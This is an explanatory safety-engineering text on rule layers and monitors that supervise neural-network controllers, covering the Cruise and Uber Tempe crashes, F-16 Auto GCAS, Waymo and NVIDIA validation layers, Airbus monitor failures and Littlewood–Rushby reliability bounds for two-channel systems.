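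Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. But when a person was under the car, pulling over was far more dangerous than standing still. No single manoeuvre is therefore safe after every collision. A context table for the taxi needs rows for the pullover as well as for the network's ordinary commands. Hobbs and colleagues similarly analysed their rule layer's own output as a possible hazard.

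Koopman suggests that, after a collision, a car should stay still until the location of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone underneath, and should briefly wait for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. A rule that kept the car still until they had assessed the scene would have required the system only to detect the impact, not to identify the pedestrian. The rule would cause some blocked lanes, for which San Francisco had already criticised Cruise. It would also need an exception for a car that stops on a railway crossing.

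When the pedestrian's body obstructed the taxi's left front wheel, the wheel spun. The software reacted to the abnormal motion by slowing the taxi to a stop, although it never detected that someone was trapped. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her farther, up to 30 metres.

Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company said the defect made cars pull over in some cases when they should have stayed still, such as after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground.

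### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter jets is a late override that has been used in service. If an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the system takes over and pulls it up. An aircraft can't stop in flight, but climbing is enough to avoid this hazard. Auto GCAS supervises human pilots, who may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target, so its service record is evidence about the override and not about neural networks.

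How late the system can act depends on how much height the aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive. In a simplified calculation, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s that curves upwards with an acceleration of 40 m/s² follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres. From a 45-degree dive, it loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 293 metres, before it flies level. If the system needs a second to respond, the aircraft falls another 141 metres. The override must therefore begin at about 434 metres above flat ground, and if it begins half a second late, the aircraft will hit the ground.

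Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, could leave more room by acting earlier, but it would then interrupt low flying that the pilot had under control. Air Combat Command, which supplies the US Air Force's combat units, says the system is required to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first save came in 2014, when the system acted at the last possible second during a steep strafing attack. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived because the system flew the recovery.

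The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither count has a date, so they may come from different years. The saves happened in real emergencies, so they are stronger evidence that a late override can work than simulated faults are. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the number of times it took over unnecessarily.

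The laboratory also states that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Of every 100 F-16 deaths that would occur without the system, it would prevent 73 or 74, leaving one or two from ground collisions and 25 from other causes. By the definitions in MIL-STD-882E, this is mitigation, since the ground remains a hazard and the system does not always succeed, although Lockheed Martin describes the purpose as helping to "eliminate" the leading cause of pilot deaths.

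Conditions also favour Auto GCAS, because the ground does not move and pulling up is nearly always the right response if enough height remains. Air Combat Command describes a related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, where the other aircraft may turn into the escape path. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, as Defence Blog notes. This helps when the system is wrong, but a network under a rule layer should not be able to override that layer, because premise 5 requires that nothing can bypass it.

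### Waymo's validation layer and NVIDIA's second stack

In 2025 and 2026, companies that use neural networks to drive cars publicly described separate checks on those networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes the car's trajectory (its path and speed over the next few seconds) and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies it. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published this account after its cars had killed pets. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, sees the post as an attempt to build trust.

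Waymo's model produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout as intermediate results, rather than converting camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo says these descriptions make it possible to validate the driving while the car is on the road. Checking a rule such as a minimum distance requires this kind of data. But the same model proposes the trajectories and generates the signals for checking them. If the validation layer relies on these signals alone, a pedestrian missing from the model's output will also be missing from the check. Waymo does not say whether the layer receives independent sensor data.

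Waymo also uses a learned model to detect dangers that a geometric check would miss. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is clear, a path past it breaks no rule about distance. The model interprets images and draws on general knowledge to recognise such a scene, and prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

As evidence, Waymo cites more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. These results depend on the network, the validation layer, the sensors and the choice of where to operate, so they cannot show what the layer alone contributed. Waymo does not publish how many trajectories the layer rejected, how many of those were dangerous, or what the car did instead. What the car did instead matters most for premise 4, because a car that rejects a trajectory at motorway speed may have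 time to try another, or may have to brake in front of a truck.

NVIDIA describes a different arrangement in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a learned system drives end to end, from sensor data to planned movement, while a conventional safety stack runs in parallel and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The second stack could therefore have a safe plan ready if the learned system fails, whereas a layer that only accepts or rejects trajectories would still have to find one. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as a component.

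A newer NVIDIA model, Alpamayo 2 Super, produces a written trace of its reasoning with each trajectory. NVIDIA says that these traces help engineers tell whether an error arose in perception, reasoning or the choice of action, and that it uses them in its safety validation. But the same model produces both outputs, so if it fails to detect a cyclist, the trace may still give a consistent explanation for driving straight ahead.

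NVIDIA cites a top award from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, as evidence of the CLA's safety. The rating covers how well the whole car protects people in a crash and helps to prevent one. It does not measure how often the conventional stack corrected the learned one, or how often neither had a safe plan.

NVIDIA offers its software for Level 4, where the car drives itself within a defined domain, and for driver assistance it calls Level 2++, which is planned for the CLA in the United States. At Level 2, a human driver has to supervise and take over if necessary, which gives the system another fallback but requires the driver to react within seconds. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state without a driver's help, so its designers must decide in advance when it should stop in its lane and when it should pull over.

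## Failures of the rule layer and the risk that remains

Premise 5 of the argument for elimination is that the layer does what its table specifies and that nothing can bypass it. Engineers have more control over this premise than over the other four, because they build the layer themselves and can keep it small. It can still be false in several ways, which the 100-litre tank illustrates:

| Failure | What happens at the tank | Possible precaution |
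|---|---|---|
| Coding error | A programmer types 95 + v instead of 95 − v, so the rule permits every inflow | Review or proof of the code |
| Late response | The network's calculations occupy the processor, and the layer closes the valve a second late | Reserved processor time, and a valve that closes unless fresh approval arrives |
| Bypass | A technician's laptop sends commands straight to the valve | Wiring that lets only the layer move the valve |
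| Shared hardware or data | A voltage dip disturbs the network and the layer together | Separate computers, power supplies and sensors |
| Switching off | An operator disables the layer after repeated false interventions | A lock that stops the network whenever the layer is off |

At the tank, a valve that closes by default prevents harm from most late responses, but some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe default. Sharing data between the network and the rule layer can do as much damage as sharing a power supply, as in the earlier example of the missed pedestrian.

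### What a proof about the table covers

A short rule table is a good candidate for formal verification. For the tank, engineers would prove that the inflow w leaving the layer is either zero or satisfies v + w ≤ 95. If the level v is above 95 litres, the layer sends zero. If v is at most 95 and the network's inflow u is no more than 95 − v, the layer passes u on, and v + u ≤ 95. If u is larger, the layer sends 95 − v, and the sum is exactly 95. These three cases cover every level and every inflow, so the result holds for any output the network could give.

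The proof still covers only what the engineers analysed, so a proof about the formula won't reveal that a programmer mistyped it in the code. Analysing the executable program would catch that error. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that tools can also generate a monitor directly from a formal statement of its requirements.

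Such a proof does not show that 95 litres is the right threshold. If someone installs a tank that holds only 90 litres, the proof remains valid but the tank overflows. Littlewood and Rushby argue that critical aircraft software generally meets its detailed requirements, and that the faults often lie in the requirements. They therefore want monitors to check properties from the system's safety case, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel between the tanks, rather than whether each program has done its assigned task.

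### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a modified Volvo XC90 on a dry road with street lighting. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel.

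According to the NTSB, the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

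Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software began "action suppression", withholding braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

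After that second, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Its design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

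The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Immediate braking at this rate would have stopped it in 19.3²/(2 × 9) = 20.7 metres, just short of her. At 7 m/s² it would have needed 26.6 metres and hit her at about 28 km/h. The limit on how quickly braking could increase would have raised the impact speed further, to roughly 50 to 55 km/h. Removing only the delay would have helped just a little, because the other limits also restricted braking.

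The Volvo's separate, factory-fitted emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies told the NTSB that both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not choose between commands from two systems. Neither reason involved false alarms. A rule to apply the harder braking command might have solved the second problem, but the first required different radar equipment or some other way to prevent interference.

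Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing another safeguard when it stopped using a second operator. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

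### Why false interventions lead people to disable safeguards

Real emergencies are rare, so even a fairly accurate layer may intervene mostly by mistake. Suppose a car needs emergency braking once in 10,000 hours and its rule layer brakes falsely once in 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the layer brakes hard 101 times, and 100 of these are false. Passengers complain, and a driver behind may not stop in time. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. This is why Uber might worry about unnecessary braking, although the NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed it.

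Switching the layer off for even a small share of the time makes it much less effective. If it catches 99% of hazardous outputs but operators disable it 10% of the time, it catches only 89.1% overall, and the share it misses rises from 1% to almost 11%. A delay like Uber's has a similar effect on hazards that require an immediate response.

Designers can also build the suppression into a system. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that two computers were supposed to move fuel between the tanks, with the healthier one sending the commands. The one selected could not transmit, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed.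 Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers normally had better data. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.

Designers worry about false alarms because they can make an accident more likely. In May 1997, another Airbus, American Airlines Flight 903, stalled several times and rolled violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The roll rates were real, and the monitor worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that implausible data was a poor sign of a failed connection, and that the designers should probably have changed the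 larger system instead of relying on a monitor.

### Why two failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a network fails on one in 1,000 demands (occasions that call for a safety response), and a rule layer that appears independent of it also fails on one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million demands. This figure is correct only if the rule layer is no more likely to fail when the network fails.

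A failure of the network usually makes a failure of the rule layer more likely, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, and the network and the layer each fail on 10% of the hard demands and never on the rest. Each then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000 demands overall. Both fail on a hard demand with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so joint failures occur on 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 demands. This is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying the two overall failure rates, even though the network and the layer have no part in common.

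In general, the probability of a joint failure is the product of the two failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. Engineers can seldom estimate this covariance. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, experiments with separately developed programs showed that independent development does not guarantee independent failures. A second program can still bring a large benefit, but an assessor can't calculate its size from the individual failure rates alone.

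### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid dealing with the covariance for one kind of system. The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. It was required to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so one might claim that its design has no faults.

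Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. "Perfect" means that B will never fail in a way that violates the critical safety properties, however long it operates. It may still have harmless faults. There are four possible cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | System succeeds | System succeeds |
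| A fails | System succeeds | Assume that the system fails |

The last cell is deliberately pessimistic, because an imperfect channel might still work on most of the demands where A fails. With this assumption, the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Multiplication is valid here because whether B contains a critical fault was settled when its developers finished it and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A will fail on the next random demand. If p_A and p_B are both one in 1,000, the system therefore fails on at most one in a million demands.

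The two numbers mean different things. A p_B of one in 1,000 means that if similar teams built B many times by the same process, about one in 1,000 of the programs would contain a critical fault. A fleet of identical machines uses only one of those programs, so either the layer works in every machine or every machine has the same fault. In the worst case, that fault makes the layer fail whenever the network does.

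Littlewood and Rushby say that if the tests used to justify a claim of perfection reveal a critical failure, the claim is lost and developers must replace the whole channel. A rule table that engineers extend after each incident therefore needs a new argument for each version. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for suitable software.

### Doubts that affect both channels

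In practice, an assessor has to estimate p_A and p_B. Even though the two events are independent when these values are known, the assessor's beliefs about the values may not be independent. For example, if A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make a fault in B more likely too.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that something common to both channels is wrong, such as a shared misunderstanding or a faulty shared component. They then assume that the system always fails if this is the case. When C is small, the bound becomes approximately

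C + p_A × p_B.

With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving p_B to 10⁻⁴ would only reduce the bound to about 10⁻⁵, because C would then account for almost all of it. British nuclear assessors do not normally accept claims below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures, so a better rule layer cannot reduce the bound much below that figure.

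Later work tried to avoid needing a single value of C. Littlewood and Povyakalo showed how an assessor can combine separate confidence in the two claims without describing how they depend on each other. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is then at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This does not give the failure probability itself, because it puts no useful limit on that probability if either claim is wrong.

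It is hard to show by testing that a program is perfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) repeats a point from earlier work that a long run without failures might mean either that the program is perfect or only that it fails extremely rarely. Under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successes would not increase confidence that the program is perfect.

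Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a failure probability no higher than a small value ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

p_A × p_B + ε × (1 − p_B).

For a reactor protection channel that faces two demands a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. But if p_A and p_B are both 10⁻³, this ε raises the bound from one in a million to about 101 in a million. An ε of 10⁻⁷ would raise it only to 1.1 in a million. The assessor still has to account for dependence between beliefs about the two channels, as with a claim of perfection.

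### The bound for a rule layer

A reactor's protection channels respond to occasional demands, whereas a network controls its machine continuously. Littlewood and Rushby adapt their result to this arrangement, in which a monitor watches an operating channel and raises an alarm if it violates a safety property. Let F be the rate at which the operating channel violates the property, p₁ the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting violations, and M₁ the rate of undetected failures from parts that both share. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

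M₁ + F × p₁.

Suppose a network produces a hazardous output once in 1,000 hours and the probability that its rule layer is imperfect is one in 1,000. If the network and rule layer share nothing, the bound is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If they share a sensor that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the bound rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 11,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the most critical systems. The sensor accounts for 91% of this bound, and a better proof of the rule table could reduce only the other 9%. The calculation also assumes that the response to an alarm prevents harm, so it depends on premise 4.

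False interventions need a separate calculation, because a monitor can be perfect at detecting violations and still raise alarms when there are none. If p₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms, g the rate of false alarms if it does, and M₂ the rate from shared parts, the total rate is at most

M₂ + g × p₂.

The network's reliability does not appear in this formula, because only the monitor can raise the alarm. If false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that p₂ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If tests show that g is no more than about 10⁻³, a p₂ of 10⁻³ may be enough. To compare designs, they multiply the rate of each failure by the harm it would cause and add the results. An unnecessary fuel warning does little harm, but blank instruments during a stall could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

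Under either formula, a rule layer does not count as perfect if its rules describe the danger poorly. The monitor on Flight 903 would have reset the displays even if it had met its requirements perfectly. How well a rule matches the danger and how accurate a sensor is both vary from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby treat them as matters of reliability. A layer that identifies pedestrians with a neural network is therefore unlikely to qualify as possibly perfect, even if a proof covers every line of its rules.

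### Coverage that falls as the network improves

For a layer that is only reliable, engineers often estimate its coverage, the share of hazardous outputs that it stops. They then multiply the network's rate of hazardous outputs by the share that the layer misses. This method seems convenient when developers keep retraining the network, because they could measure coverage once and then test only the network.

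A rule layer's coverage, the share of hazardous events it stops, depends on which mistakes the network makes. Suppose a network causes 100 hazardous events in a year and the layer stops 99% of them, leaving one. After retraining, the network causes only 10, but most of these are hard for the layer to catch, and it stops 80%, leaving two. The system as a whole is now twice as dangerous, even though the network alone is ten times safer. For retraining to make the system safer, the layer would have had to stop more than 90% of the 10 events.

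In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this can happen. They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor without machine learning used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and braked if a crash was imminent. The monitor stayed the same throughout.

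Each version of the network drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first let the network drive without the monitor. They then replayed the same journeys and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before each recorded crash. Coverage was the share of crashes it prevented. These were the results with twice the usual number of vehicles:

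| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 26%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose by 18%. By stage 5 the network handled more of the situations that the monitor could handle, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were hard for the monitor to prevent. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who reused the coverage from stage 2 would have predicted a stage 5 rate of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

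The monitor still reduced crashes at every stage, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. But the test favoured the monitor, which could brake only when a crash was about to happen and so could not cause one by braking on a false alarm. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was far less safe than a real product and that their numbers do not carry over to real vehicles. They trained the network only once, so the results do not show how often such a reversal occurs, but a safety case cannot assume that it will not. It is also unclear whether training the network on the monitor's alerts would make the effect worse, since the network might learn to avoid exactly the mistakes that the monitor can catch.

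Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids this problem because it does not depend on coverage. A perfect layer stops every relevant failure whichever mistakes the network makes, and Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect one stops none. After retraining, engineers have to estimate the network's failure rate again, but they can keep the old value of p₁ if the new network does not create hazards outside the layer's specification. The lidar monitor is known to miss some crashes, so its p₁ is 1. The monitor therefore does not lower the bound, and engineers have to test it together with the network after each retraining.

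### How much of the safety case the layer can carry

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) presents safety monitors as a way to reduce the burden of assuring machine-learning components. The results above limit how much a rule layer can reduce that burden.

Littlewood and Rushby cite an aviation recommendation under which a function at Level A, which demands the most rigorous assurance, can combine an operating channel at the less demanding Level C with a monitor at Level A. By this reasoning, a rule layer needs more rigorous evidence than the network it supervises. The network still needs some evidence, because its failure rate F is part of the bound. If the network produces a hazardous output every hour, a p₁ of one in 1,000 gives a bound as high as 10⁻³ per hour.

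The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues require developers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim in the safety case might not hold. Some defeaters, such as a log showing that a forbidden command reached the valve, contradict the claim. Others, such as a failure to test the layer on a fully loaded processor, only weaken the evidence for it. Developers have to answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to convert such doubts into a numerical confidence is a research topic, and they expect that many assessments will have to be qualitative. A developer who claims a p₁ of one in 1,000 therefore has to defend the judgement behind that number as well as the proof of the code.
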